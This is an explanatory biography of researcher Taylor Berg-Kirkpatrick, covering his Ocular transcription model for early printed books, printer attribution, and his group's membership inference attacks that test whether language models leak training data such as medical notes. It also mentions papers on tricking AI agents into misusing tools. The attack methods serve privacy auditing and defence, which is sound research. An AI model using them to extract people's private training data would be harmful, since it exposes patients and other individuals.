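# The career and research of Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick

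## Who is Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, and where has he worked?

Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick is an associate professor of computer science at the University of California San Diego, where he runs a research group called the BergLab. He works on machine learning and natural language processing, the part of computing that deals with human language. His subjects include large language models, music, early printed books and cuneiform tablets. According to UC San Diego's *Faculty Profiles*, these are all "structured human data", meaning things people make that have some hidden order, and his group tries to recover that order without labelled examples. A smaller part of his work, most of it since 2021, concerns what language models leak about their training data and how attackers can misuse them.

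### Three ideas the work relies on

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting words or characters from their context. Phone keyboards use one to suggest the next word. After "see you", the phone suggests "tomorrow" rather than "turnip" because "tomorrow" follows those words far more often in the text the model learned from. A model that predicts the next word scores a whole sentence by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. Other language models fill in a gap using the words on both sides.

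A generative model is a probabilistic account of how data came about. One can run it forwards to produce new data, or backwards to infer the hidden causes of data one already has. Take a shopping list that has been out in the rain, with a word on it that could be "milk" or "silk". Working backwards means asking how often each word appears on shopping lists, and how likely each would be, once written and rained on, to leave this particular smudge. Suppose "milk" is 200 times as common on such lists, but the smudge fits "silk" four times better. Then "milk" is still 50 times as likely. This is Bayes' rule:

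P(word | smudge) ∝ P(word) × P(smudge | word)

The first factor on the right is a very small language model. The second describes what rain does to ink.

Unsupervised learning is learning from data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. For example, someone can sort a jar of foreign coins into kinds by size, colour and markings without knowing what any of them is worth. But with no answer key to check against, they might sort the coins wrongly, such as by how worn they are. A good generative model reduces that risk by building in some knowledge of where the data came from, such as the fact that mints strike many copies of each coin design. Much of Berg-Kirkpatrick's early research was about finding the right knowledge to build in.

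### From Berkeley to San Diego

Berg-Kirkpatrick's earliest publication listed in dblp, a large computer science bibliography, is the 2008 conference paper "Learning Bilingual Lexicons from Monolingual Corpora". It is about building a two-language dictionary from separate collections of text in each language. He wrote it with Aria Haghighi, Percy Liang and Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley.

Klein later supervised his doctorate there. His dissertation, *Unsupervised Analysis of Structured Human Artifacts*, covers the transcription of piano music. He and Klein published a paper on that subject in 2014, so he is unlikely to have finished the dissertation much before then.

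He then became an assistant professor of language technologies at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. UC San Diego's profile confirms the post but doesn't say when he started. His publications give only a rough indication of the date. He stopped publishing regularly with Klein in 2016, and his first paper with Kartik Goyal, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, appeared in 2017.

He also had some connection with Semantic Machines, a company that developed conversational AI. Patent Leaderboard's *Taylor Darwin Berg-Kirkpatrick* lists him as co-inventor on two of its patents, one for a conversational assistant and one for a way of tracking the state of a dialogue. Both were granted in 2019, but patents often take years to be approved, so the date is weak evidence of when he did the work. Several of his co-authors also had ties to the company. When Microsoft bought it in 2018, SiliconANGLE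 (2018) named Klein and Liang, two of his three co-authors on that first paper, among the researchers Microsoft was gaining. Jacob Andreas and David Hall, both co-authors from 2014, are also named on the patents. None of this shows that he held a job there, and neither his university biography nor his home page mentions one. He could have been an employee, a consultant or something looser.

Berg-Kirkpatrick moved to UC San Diego in 2018, and BergLab announced the completed move on its news page on October 10. In August 2022 the lab announced on the same page that he had won a CAREER grant, which the US National Science Foundation gives to early-career academics, for his project "Modeling Language Evolution via Deep Probabilistic Factorization". He was still an assistant professor at the time, according to *A Trifecta*, his UC San Diego department's article on the award. Two colleagues, Ndapa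 Nakashole and Rose Yu, won the same grant in that round, and Yu has since written several papers with him.

Berg-Kirkpatrick is now an associate professor at UC San Diego, according to his home page, *Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick*. The university's profile also places him there. LLMpeople, an online directory, mistakenly lists him at UCLA in its entry, *Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick*.

### Collaborators

His longest collaboration is with Klein, on parsing, summarization, decipherment, and statistical methods for testing whether one language system is really better than another. Greg Durrett joined them on the 2013 paper behind Ocular, a program that transcribes early printed books, and on a 2016 paper about summarizing documents. Durrett also worked with Berg-Kirkpatrick on a 2023 paper about steering generated text by having a large language model repeatedly propose rewrites of the whole passage.

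Graham Neubig, of Carnegie Mellon, co-wrote 16 of Berg-Kirkpatrick's conference papers listed in dblp, and Junxian He, a former doctoral student, co-wrote 11. Most of that work is on generative models of text. Their best-known joint subject is efficient fine-tuning, which means adapting a large trained model to a new task by training only a small number of parameters. A 2022 paper by He, Neubig, Berg-Kirkpatrick and two others put several such methods into one framework. Berg-Kirkpatrick also worked with Neubig and John Wieting on measuring whether two sentences mean the same thing. According to the abstracts on his ACL Anthology page, a system from that project was released in 2022 with trained models for English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Russian, Turkish and Chinese that could run on an ordinary processor.

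In music he works mainly with Julian McAuley and Shlomo Dubnov, both at UC San Diego. One or both of them co-wrote 18 of his 21 conference papers on music and audio. Hao-Wen Dong, another former doctoral student, led several of these, including MusPy, a software toolkit for generating music as notes, and CLIPSep, a system that picks one sound out of a mixture based on a user's description in words. CLIPSep learns from unlabelled videos, so his interest in unsupervised learning extends to sound.

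Berg-Kirkpatrick studies early printing with Christopher Warren, a literary scholar, and Max G'Sell, a statistician, both at Carnegie Mellon. In their project, Print and Probability, they try to identify the printers of books that don't name them. Damaged type is one kind of evidence, since a cracked letter leaves the same flaw wherever a printer uses it. BergLab's publication list includes an article from the project in *Shakespeare Quarterly* on who printed Shakespeare's Fourth Folio.

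Berg-Kirkpatrick has worked with Reza Shokri, who studies privacy in machine learning, on a 2022 paper about how much language models trained on medical notes reveal about those notes, and on a 2024 paper about detecting machine-written text. He has also written with the security researcher Earlence Fernandes about tricking AI agents into misusing their tools.

### Former students

Berg-Kirkpatrick writes that his students lead nearly all of the group's work, and the order of names on the papers supports this. Up to 2015, he is first author of ten conference papers. After that, dblp lists him first only once, on a 2020 paper about predicting numbers in text, and the preprint lists his student Daniel Spokoyny first. This matters when judging his own views from the group's papers, because someone else usually ran the experiments and drafted the text.

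BergLab announced eight doctoral defences between July 2021 and April 2024. Four of the students went first to universities or research institutes and four to companies. Harsh Jhamtani joined Semantic Machines, which was by then part of Microsoft.

Four former doctoral students are now faculty members, by Berg-Kirkpatrick's own current list:

- Niloofar Mireshghallah is at Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, where he once taught. She defended a thesis on safety risks in language models in April 2023 and then went to the University of Washington as a postdoctoral researcher. Many of her earlier papers carry the name Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah.
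- Kartik Goyal is at Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech's *Kartik Goyal* confirms that he joined its School of Interactive Computing as an assistant professor after two years at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.
- Junxian He defended in May 2022 and was then about to join Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Berg-Kirkpatrick now lists him at "HKU", the usual abbreviation for the University of Hong Kong.
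- Hao-Wen Dong is at the University of Michigan.

### What he publishes on

Raw counts of his papers are misleading because bibliographies count some works more than once. CSAuthors' *Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick* lists at least 165 papers up to October 2025, but eight of its entries are versions of a single music dataset. As of March 2025, dblp listed 108 conference papers and 101 "informal" records. Nearly all the informal records are preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal publication.

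Of those 101 records, 82 are earlier copies of conference papers, some under different titles. For example, "Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods" became "An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models", with the same five authors. The table excludes these copies and two datasets, and counts each of the remaining 127 works once, under one subject.

| Subject | Conference papers | Informal records only | Total | Share |
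| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language and text models | 56 | 9 | 65 | 51% |
| Music and audio | 21 | 7 | 28 | 22% |
| Historical documents and ancient scripts | 12 | 0 | 12 | 9% |
| Images and video | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| Privacy and security | 7 | 2 | 9 | 7% |
| Recommendation systems | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2% |

Of the nine works in the privacy and security row, four are about what language models leak about their training data, or how to make them leak less. One is the paper on detecting machine-written text. Two, from 2017, use language processing to analyse online markets where criminals trade, and are unrelated to the safety of AI models. The last two are the papers with Fernandes on AI agents, which dblp listed only as preprints.

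The works are sorted mostly by title, and a few could sit in another row. For example, a 2021 paper by Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick is about disguising the style of a text so that automatic classifiers treat its author more fairly. It is under language here, and moving it to privacy and security would raise that row's share to 8%. Counting only works from 2021 onwards, when the work on language models' privacy begins, would raise the share a bit more, to 7 works out of 73, or about a tenth.

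dblp also misses some things. It has no entry for the Shakespeare article, or for a study in the *Journal of Experimental Biology* that used motion sensors to work out what small animals were doing. (*The Economist* covered that research, which was on chipmunks, in 2016.)

CSAuthors adds 16 new works for the rest of 2025 up to October, not counting a retitled music paper as new. Two of them fall under privacy and security. One is about getting music and video generators to reproduce memorized material by feeding them words that only sound like the original, and the other describes a system that engages with online scammers. These two bring the privacy and security share to 11 of 143 works, or just under 8%.

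## What did he do at Berkeley, and how does Ocular read old books?

In 2010, while he was at Berkeley, Berg-Kirkpatrick and three colleagues published a general method for building a person's knowledge of a task into an unsupervised model. Ocular, a 2013 program for transcribing early printed books, uses the same mathematics to learn the shapes of letters.

### Weighted features instead of a table

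One task in the 2010 paper is part-of-speech induction, which means sorting the words of a text into classes such as nouns and verbs without any labelled examples. The standard generative model for this is the hidden Markov model, which treats a text as a chain of hidden classes. Each class depends on the one before it and produces one word. The model stores the probability of every word given every class in a large table. "Quickly" and "unhurriedly" have separate entries, so what the model learns about one doesn't help with the other.

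Berg-Kirkpatrick, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2010), in *Painless Unsupervised Learning with Features*, replaced the table with a formula:

P(word | class) = exp(w · f(word, class)) / Σ exp(w · f(word′, class))

Here f(word, class) is a list of features, each 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't, and w holds a weight for each feature. The product w · f adds up the weights of the features that apply. The exponential makes the result positive, and dividing by the sum over every word′ in the vocabulary makes the probabilities add up to one.

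The formula can do exactly what the table did if it has one feature for each pair of word and class. The improvement comes from adding features that many words share, such as containing a digit, starting with a capital or containing a particular string of up to three letters. "Quickly" and "unhurriedly" both contain "ly", so evidence about the class of one counts towards the other.

The researchers tested this on *Wall Street Journal* text. Their program sorted the words into 45 unnamed groups, and they labeled each group with the part of speech that gave the highest accuracy. The ordinary hidden Markov model got 63.1% of words right, and the version with features got 75.5%. A rival kind of model with the same features got only 59.6%, so features alone don't explain the gain. The training method also mattered. Adjusting the weights directly to make the text more probable produced the 75.5%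 result, while expectation maximization, the method Ocular uses, reached 68.1%.

### Why early print defeats ordinary text recognition

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns pictures of text into text. It works well on modern documents, where the fonts are familiar and the letters sit on a straight line. Early printers used type whose exact letter shapes are unrecorded. Until the early 1800s, type often included the long s (ſ), which looks much like an f. The pieces of type were uneven and sat at different heights, so the lines of text weren't straight. Uneven inking filled the gaps in some letters and left strokes missing from others. Spelling also varied, so a program built for modern spelling may reject a correct reading.

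These problems make each other worse. It is hard to tell where one letter ends and the next begins without knowing the letters' shapes, and hard to learn those shapes without knowing where each letter starts and ends.

The font in an early printed book may be unknown, but every "a" in it has the same underlying shape. Reading it is therefore a bit like breaking a cipher, where each unfamiliar symbol consistently stands for the same letter. Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein had published on breaking ciphers in 2011.

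### A model of the printing press

Berg-Kirkpatrick, Durrett and Klein, in *Unsupervised Transcription of Historical Documents*, the 2013 paper behind Ocular, wrote down a generative model of how a press produces a line of print. It has four parts:

P(E, T, R, X) = P(E) × P(T | E) × P(R) × P(X | E, T, R)

E is the text, T the layout, R the inking and X the pixels of the scanned image.

1. The language model, P(E), produces the text one character at a time. The probability of each character depends on the five before it.
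2. The typesetting model, P(T | E), gives each character three widths: one for the letter itself and one for the blank space on either side. An "m" usually gets a wider box than an "i".
3. The inking model, P(R), gives each character a level of darkness and a vertical shift. These don't depend on which letter it is.
4. The rendering model, P(X | E, T, R), produces the pixels. Each letter in the font has a grid of weights that describes its shape. The model squeezes the grid to the chosen width, moves it up or down, and smooths it more or less depending on the ink. It then turns each weight into the probability that a pixel is black, using the 2010 formula with only two outcomes, black and white.

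To read a page, Ocular runs this process backwards and looks for the text, layout and inking that best account for the pixels.

Suppose the "h" in "the" is smudged, and ink has filled the gap at the foot of the letter so that it looks like a "b". The language model makes "h" 1,000 times as probable as "b" after an initial "t" (an invented figure). The typesetting model doesn't help, since both letters fit the box equally well.

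With normal inking, an "h" should leave a white gap at its foot, so black pixels there are very improbable. If "b" fits those pixels a million times better, it is 1,000 times more likely overall, and the program reads "tbe". But the inking model also allows for heavy ink, which makes black pixels in the gap quite likely. That might cut the advantage of "b" to a factor of 20, which would make "h" 50 times more likely overall, with a probability of about 98%.

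### Learning the font without transcribed pages

That calculation requires the shapes of "h" and "b" in this printer's font, which Ocular has to learn from the page it is reading. It learns them by expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps.

Ocular starts with a blend of modern fonts, and for the long s, a mixture of "f" and a vertical bar. In the expectation step, it uses its current letter shapes to calculate how probable each character is at each place on the page. In the maximization step, it adjusts the shapes and widths to fit the images better, with each image weighted by those probabilities. The smudged letter above would count 98% towards the shape of "h" and 2% towards "b". Because the model treats the filled gap as an effect of heavy ink, the learned "h" can keep its gap.

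Ocular then repeats the two steps with the improved font. Nobody has to transcribe a page first, because the language model supplies much of the information that a transcription would. If Ocular mixed up two common letters, the text would be gibberish, to which the language model assigns a very low probability.

### How accurate was it?

The 2013 test used 30 images of 30 lines each. Twenty came from the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, at ten-year intervals from 1715 to 1905. The other ten came from Trove, the National Library of Australia's collection of digitized newspapers. The main measure was word error rate, which is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the transcription, divided by the number of words in the correct text.

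| System | Old Bailey | Trove | All 30 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesseract | 54.8% | 59.3% | 56.3% |
| ABBYY FineReader | 40.0% | 49.2% | 43.1% |
| Ocular | 28.1% | 33.0% | 29.7% |

Overall, Ocular's word error rate was 31% lower than that of FineReader, the leading commercial system, and 47% lower than that of Tesseract, Google's open-source program. Neither of the other systems specially handled the long s, so the researchers also compared all three on later documents that don't use it. There, Ocular's error rate was 35% lower than FineReader's and 50% lower than Tesseract's.

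These figures are for a language model trained on the *New York Times*, which is a poor match for Georgian court reports. Training it on other Old Bailey proceedings cut the error rate on the court reports from 28.1% to 24.1%.

The researchers also tested Ocular on the Old Bailey images with parts of the model switched off. Without font learning, the error rate rose by 8 points, which would still have left Ocular ahead of FineReader. Removing the ink levels added 16 points and removing the vertical shifts added 22, and either change would have put Ocular behind FineReader. Allowing for crooked type and uneven ink therefore improved accuracy more than learning an unknown font, Ocular's most striking ability.

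Ocular still got more than a quarter of the words wrong on average, and 70% wrong on one badly degraded newspaper. That accuracy is good enough for some kinds of searching, but a historian would want to check any quotation against the page.

Large ink blots remained a problem, but because Ocular is a generative model, it can treat blotted pixels as missing. On a 1719 page with ink showing through from the facing page, the researchers marked the blots by hand, and Ocular filled in most of the hidden words from context. The error rate fell from 58% to 19%.

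### Better typesetting and mixed languages

The first version treated each letter's vertical position as independent of its neighbours'. In real books the baseline drifts gradually, so *Improved Typesetting Models for Historical OCR* (Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein, 2014) made large vertical jumps between neighbouring letters improbable. It also replaced the slow search through possible readings with a simpler one that keeps only the most promising candidates. The time needed for a typical 30-line document fell from 63 minutes to 2.4.

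Word error fell by 22% on Trove, from 33.0% to 25.6%, and by 11% on a new set of Old Bailey pages. Only part of this improvement came from the better model of baselines. The faster search was also more accurate, which surprised the researchers, and by itself it lowered the Trove error to 30.7%. Another addition, which learned italic and ordinary type separately, identified italics well but made the transcriptions slightly worse.

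Books printed in the Americas before 1601 can mix Spanish, Latin and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, on a single page. Garrette, Alpert-Abrams and colleagues (2015) adapted Ocular to these books in *Unsupervised Code-Switching for Multilingual Historical Document Transcription*. They gave it a separate language model for each language and let it switch between them only at the start of a word. They assigned switches a very low prior probability, so Ocular made one only when the image gave strong evidence for it.

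They dealt with old spelling by changing the language models' training text. Experts wrote rules that turned modern spellings into old ones, including printers' shorthand such as "mẽtira" for "mentira" (Spanish for "lie"). Without such rules, Ocular had read "mẽtira" as "merita", a different word. Across five books, the two changes together cut the share of wrong characters from 12.3% to 10.5%. Some mistakes occurred because the language model's predictions outweighed the printed evidence. For example, Ocular often turned the printed "numero" into the modern "número". Garrette and Alpert-Abrams addressed the need for both faithful and modernized text in a follow-up without Berg-Kirkpatrick, *An Unsupervised Model of Orthographic Variation for Historical Document Transcription* (2016).

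### Who set the type in Shakespeare's First Folio?

Old spellings make a book harder to transcribe, but they can also be evidence of who made it. Compositors, the workers who arranged the metal type, had some freedom over spelling when Shakespeare's First Folio was printed in 1623. In 1963, the scholar Charlton Hinman divided the Folio's pages among five compositors based on how they spelled "do", "go" and "here".

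Ryskina, Alpert-Abrams and colleagues automated this kind of attribution in *Automatic Compositor Attribution in the First Folio of Shakespeare* (2017). In their model, each page has a hidden compositor with his own habits of spelling and comma spacing. The spelling part uses weighted features from the 2010 paper, so the model can learn that a compositor tends to drop the "u" in words like "young". Expectation maximization then sorts the pages into groups.

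Using Ocular's transcription, the best version agreed with Hinman's attribution on 86.7% of pages, compared with 66.6% for a simpler model limited to his three words. A careful human transcription raised the best figure by only about one percentage point, even though Ocular got 10–15% of characters wrong in most plays. Ocular also measured the exact width of the space after each comma, and adding that evidence to the spelling features improved agreement by about ten points. But these figures are for the best of several versions, and one that used every kind of evidence agreed on 82.5%.

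It is also unclear how often Hinman was right, so the model may be reproducing scholars' mistakes along with their insights. Ryskina and her co-authors took no side in what they called a "heated debate" about whether scholars can identify compositors this way. In *Typecase Attributions for the Shakespeare First Folio*, Rizvi (2020) has since argued that the printers used only two cases of type for the whole book, and has urged caution about identifying particular compositors.

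### Print and Probability

Damaged type is firmer evidence than spelling, and the Print and Probability team looks for it in books whose printers hid their names, often for fear of censorship. An early case was *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 pamphlet in defence of a free press. Ocular cut out individual letters, and the researchers matched damaged ones by eye. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they identified the printers as Simmons, Paine and Dexter.

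Automating the matching is difficult because ink changes the look of a letter more than damage does. Goyal, Dyer and colleagues (2020) worked on the related problem of sorting images of a letter by the metal shape that produced them, in *A Probabilistic Generative Model for Typographical Analysis of Early Modern Printing*. Their model first shifts, rotates and slants a template to match each image as closely as it can. A neural network then accounts for the remaining differences, such as those caused by ink. On artificial images, the resulting groups scored 0.73 out of 1 for how well they matched the true shapes. Ocular's more rigid rendering model scored 0.42, and a flexible neural model with no built-in knowledge of printing scored 0.22.

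In *Contrastive Attention Networks for Attribution of Early Modern Print*, Vogler, Goyal and colleagues (2023) went on to match the damage itself. They had few known matches to learn from, so they made their own by adding the same bend or break to two images of a letter and varying the ink. They then trained a neural network to compare corresponding spots on the two images. In a test with 1,000 decoys, the network placed 58% of the true matches among its top five suggestions, compared with 40% for a simple comparison of pixels.

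They then tried it on an edition of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* with a false date and publisher on its title page. The network compared 246 damaged letters with more than 500,000 letters from 138 other books. An expert judged its suggestions without seeing the printers' names and was confident of 31 matches with books printed by John Richardson and nine with books printed by John Darby, an earlier suspect. That supports the team's earlier identification of Richardson as the printer, which they had made by hand. But these are raw totals, and a printer with more books in the collection has more chances to match.

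The project has also covered Shakespeare's Fourth Folio, in which the title of *Hamlet* contains the misprint "RPINCE of DENMARK". The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Infamous Typo in Shakespeare Folio Sheds Light on His Growing Status* shows a damaged capital W from the book matched to the printer Robert Everingham's type.

The group's 2024 paper, *Clustering Running Titles to Understand the Printing of Early Modern Books* (Vogler, Goyal and colleagues), is about how books were printed rather than who printed them. Printers set the main text afresh for every page but often reused the headings at the top, so a change in the headings can reveal a second press, a pause or a page reprinted after censorship. The paper compares two ways of grouping these headings in eight books. A simple method, which measured the ink in each column of pixels and counted the differences between the resulting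 sequences, did clearly better than a modern neural network for images.

The project now has a public database of unusual letters, the Catalog of Distinctive Type. Bender reports in *A Lab for the Humanities* that the project received new funding from Schmidt Sciences in December 2025 to explore further uses of AI.

### Dedicated systems and general models

Ocular's error rates look poor by today's standards. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026), Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues tested two newer models on about 10,000 lines of historical English print, mostly from the eighteenth century. TrOCR, a dedicated text recognition model, got 3.9% of words wrong, and Qwen, a general model that handles both images and text, got 2.5%. The comparison with Ocular is rough because the pages differ and because both models were first trained on some 195,000 images of lines paired with their text,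 while Ocular needed no such pairs.

Qwen also had extra training on old print, so its win doesn't settle the question in favor of general models. Many of the best dedicated systems are now general models adapted in this way. *CHURRO* (2025) describes a small one that averaged 82.3% accuracy on printed historical pages in 18 languages. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no special training, scored slightly lower at 80.9%. Gemini was better on English and the small model on German.

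In *METATR*, Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) compared 16 systems on 453 images, most of them historical. Companies' closed models were the most consistent overall, but results still varied a lot. On three images from nineteenth-century German newspapers, Gemini 3 Pro got 5.7% of characters wrong, the dedicated academic system PeroOCR got 6.1% wrong, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 39.2% wrong. The general models tested date from 2025, so the results probably understate what the latest ones can do.

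Older OCR programs have fallen well behind. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Tesseract got 20.9% of characters wrong on average in historical documents from Uruguay, while Surya-OCR, a newer dedicated model, got 8.9% wrong.

A model can have a low error rate and still change spellings that matter a lot to historians. Vesalainen and colleagues found that Qwen sometimes replaced old spellings with more regular ones, while TrOCR stayed closer to the original. A wrong but plausible word is harder to notice than gibberish. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites a test on eighteenth-century Russian texts that found the opposite error, "over-historicisation", in which models make the text look older than it is. Either error could ruin a study of compositors, because spelling differences such as "do" and "doe" are the evidence.

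Even a perfect transcription isn't enough to identify a printer, because it doesn't show which piece of metal made each letter. Ocular also records where each letter sits on the page, and the Print and Probability team used it to locate letters in the 2023 study.

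## How did his group test whether language models reveal their training data?

From 2021, some of Berg-Kirkpatrick's students and colleagues tested whether language models reveal their training texts and looked for ways to prevent this. Niloofar Mireshghallah led much of this research during her doctorate. BergLab lists her thesis as "Auditing and Mitigating Safety Risks in Large Language Models".

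Much of her work is about memorization, in which a model retains particular training examples as well as the general patterns in them. A model trained on a company's email should learn that "kind" often comes before "regards". If it also completes "My account number is" with one employee's real number, it has memorized something it shouldn't have.

### Hiding the author

The standard protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model and adds random noise during training. It comes with a mathematical guarantee but makes the model's predictions worse, especially for people with little data.

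Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Regularization*, tried a more targeted approach. Mireshghallah did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, and all her co-authors except Berg-Kirkpatrick were at Microsoft. They trained a model to minimize

total loss = prediction loss + λ × privacy loss

The prediction loss is low when the model predicts the next word well. The privacy loss is low when the model's internal summary of a text reveals little about its author, and λ sets the balance between the two. In one version, a second network guesses the author from the summary, and training pushes the language model towards summaries that make every author look equally likely. The other version works without a second network, by pushing apart the summaries of texts by the same author and pulling together those of texts by different authors.

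To measure memorization, the researchers planted sequences of random words in corporate emails and Reddit posts, then calculated how easily someone could extract them from the trained model. They compared models that predicted text about equally well. For sequences repeated more than nine times per user, their methods leaked less than differential privacy, and for rarer ones the results were similar. Their methods also treated users more evenly. With differential privacy, the loss of quality differed by 29 points between the five email users with the most data and the five with the least. With the new methods the gap was 7 points. (The points are of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.)

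The comparison makes the new methods look a little better than they are. To keep the differentially private models usable, the researchers had to reduce the noise so much that the privacy guarantee was almost meaningless. The new methods have no guarantee either, and the researchers didn't design them to stop membership inference, which became Mireshghallah's next subject.

### Why a low loss proves little

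Membership inference tests whether a given example was in a model's training data. The tester already has the text and learns only a yes or no, but that can be enough to do harm. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train a hospital's model also learns that the person was a patient. Researchers also use these tests to gauge memorization, since the tests work only if the model behaves differently on its training examples than on other text.

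The simplest test uses the model's loss on a text, which is the negative log-probability the model assigns to it. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the test flags any text with a loss below some threshold as training data. But a sentence like "The patient was discharged home" has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and an odd description of a rare disease can have a high loss even if it was in the training data.

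Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, corrected for this with a reference model, a second model trained on similar but separate data, which shows how predictable a text is in general. Their test calculates

L(s) = log[p(s; reference) / p(s; target)]

where s is the text and the target is the model under test. The lower L(s) is, the stronger the evidence that s is a member.

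Suppose a stock phrase has a log-probability of -20 under the target and -21 under the reference, so L = -21 - (-20) = -1. A rare phrase has log-probabilities of -60 and -75, so L = -15. The rare phrase is more likely to be a member, because the target makes it more than three million times as probable as the reference does, compared with only about 2.7 times for the stock phrase. A test based on loss alone would pick the stock phrase, because its loss is 20 and the rare phrase's is 60.

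### Getting a probability from a model that fills gaps

The 2022 study was about masked language models such as BERT, which fill in hidden words. These models give a probability for each hidden word, but L(s) requires a probability for the whole text.

Combining the word probabilities isn't straightforward, because they may contradict each other. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) gives an example with two-word texts and a vocabulary of "a" and "b". When the first word is hidden, the model gives a 99% chance that it matches the second. When the second word is hidden, the model gives each option a 50% chance, whatever the first word is. No set of probabilities for whole texts is consistent with both predictions, because if the first word depends on the second, the second must also depend on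 the first.

Their solution was to treat the masked model as an energy-based model, which gives every text a score called its energy:

p(s) = exp(-E(s)) / Z

Probable texts have low energy, E. One way to calculate E is to hide each word in turn and add up the model's losses on the hidden words. A text's probability is exp(-E) divided by Z, the sum of exp(-E) over every possible text, so that the probabilities add up to one. There are far too many texts for anyone to calculate Z. Goyal and his co-authors wanted to generate text, and their method only needed the ratio between two texts' probabilities under one model, so Z cancelled out.

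The membership test compares one text under two models, and each model has its own Z. But taking logs gives

L(s) = E(s; target) - E(s; reference) + constant

The constant depends on the two models and shifts every text's score equally, so the tester can ignore it and set the threshold to match. In the invented example, the rare phrase would still score 14 lower than the stock phrase. To save time, Mireshghallah and colleagues hid a random 15% of the words at a time and averaged over several such patterns.

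### The test on medical notes

Earlier tests of masked models had been inconclusive or had suggested that these models memorize very little. Mireshghallah and her co-authors tried their method on ClinicalBERT models, which other researchers had trained on MIMIC-III, a collection of about 1.2 million medical notes on 46,520 patients. They used PubMed-BERT, a model trained on biomedical research texts, as the reference. The method had to distinguish the MIMIC-III notes used to train the models from those left out of training.

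They reported two main measures:

- Recall is the share of true members that the test flags. A test could reach 100% by flagging everything, so the researchers set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 10%, meaning that the test wrongly flags 10% of non-members.
- AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, covers every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

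The ratio test had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for loss alone. With each test wrongly flagging about 10% of non-members, the ratio test caught 79.2% of members and the loss test caught 15.6%. When the researchers pooled all of a patient's notes, the ratio test identified every patient in the training data.

They also tested a model whose training texts each began with the patient's name. Names are hard to predict, so adding them raised the loss on the training texts. The AUC of the loss test fell to 0.56, while that of the ratio test rose to 0.96. However, the non-members in this experiment had no names, so the ratio test may partly have been detecting this difference in format.

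### Which kinds of fine-tuning leak most?

Companies often fine-tune a public model on small, private datasets, so leaks at this stage can do more damage. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022), Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 in several ways and used the original GPT-2 as the reference model.

On Wikipedia text, with the false positive rate again at 10%, the test identified 81.6% of the training examples when the researchers had trained only the model's head, the last layer, which produces the word predictions. It identified 19.2% when they had trained the whole model and 15.2% when they had trained only small added modules called adapters. The gap between the first two results is surprising because full fine-tuning changes more than three times as many parameters as training the head. The researchers suspected that the head memorizes more because it is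 next to the output. They also found that memorization kept growing after the model stopped improving at predicting new text, so stopping training earlier would protect privacy with little loss in performance.

For a second measure, the researchers planted a six-digit secret in the training data 50 times and measured how easily someone could extract it. The results complicate the ranking from the first measure, because on two of the three datasets a larger type of adapter exposed the secret more than head-only training did. On both measures, the smallest adapters leaked least, and full fine-tuning leaked less than head-only training.

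A later paper, *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), supports the finding about the head with a bigger model, LLaMA2-7B. It reports AUCs reaching above 0.8 for methods such as head-only training and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices. LoRA also trains few parameters, so training fewer parameters does not by itself protect the data. P-tuning, which trains an artificial prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, had AUCs between 0.55 and 0.65 on one dataset.

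*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) criticizes the 2022 study's use of recall because membership tests miss many memorized examples and so may understate memorization. The 2022 paper similarly warns that while high recall is good evidence of memorization, low recall may only mean that the test was weak.

### Near-copies instead of a reference model

A good reference model needs data similar to the target's training data, and for private data an attacker may have none. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, replaced the reference model with near-copies of the text itself:

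score(s) = loss(s) - average loss of the near-copies

The group used BERT to make 100 copies of each text, each with one word changed. For example, "Shares fell sharply" might become "Stocks fell sharply". The two sentences are about equally likely in general, so if the model being tested gives the original a much higher probability, the original was probably in its training data.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia. The table shows the results for news at a stricter false positive rate of 1%.

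| Test | Members found | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss alone | 3.50% | 0.64 |
| Realistic reference models | 4.24–4.91% | 0.75–0.78 |
| Near-copies | 8.29% | 0.79 |
| Reference trained on data from the same source | 18.90% | 0.94 |

The test using near-copies identified more than twice as many members as loss alone. It also beat the reference models an outsider could realistically build, although one of them had a higher AUC on tweets. A reference model trained on data from the same source as the target's did far better than any of these methods, which shows that the ratio test can depend heavily on its reference.

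Differential privacy worked well as a defence here. Even with a fairly loose guarantee, it cut the share of members found from 8.29% to 1.52%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing.

### Memorized songs

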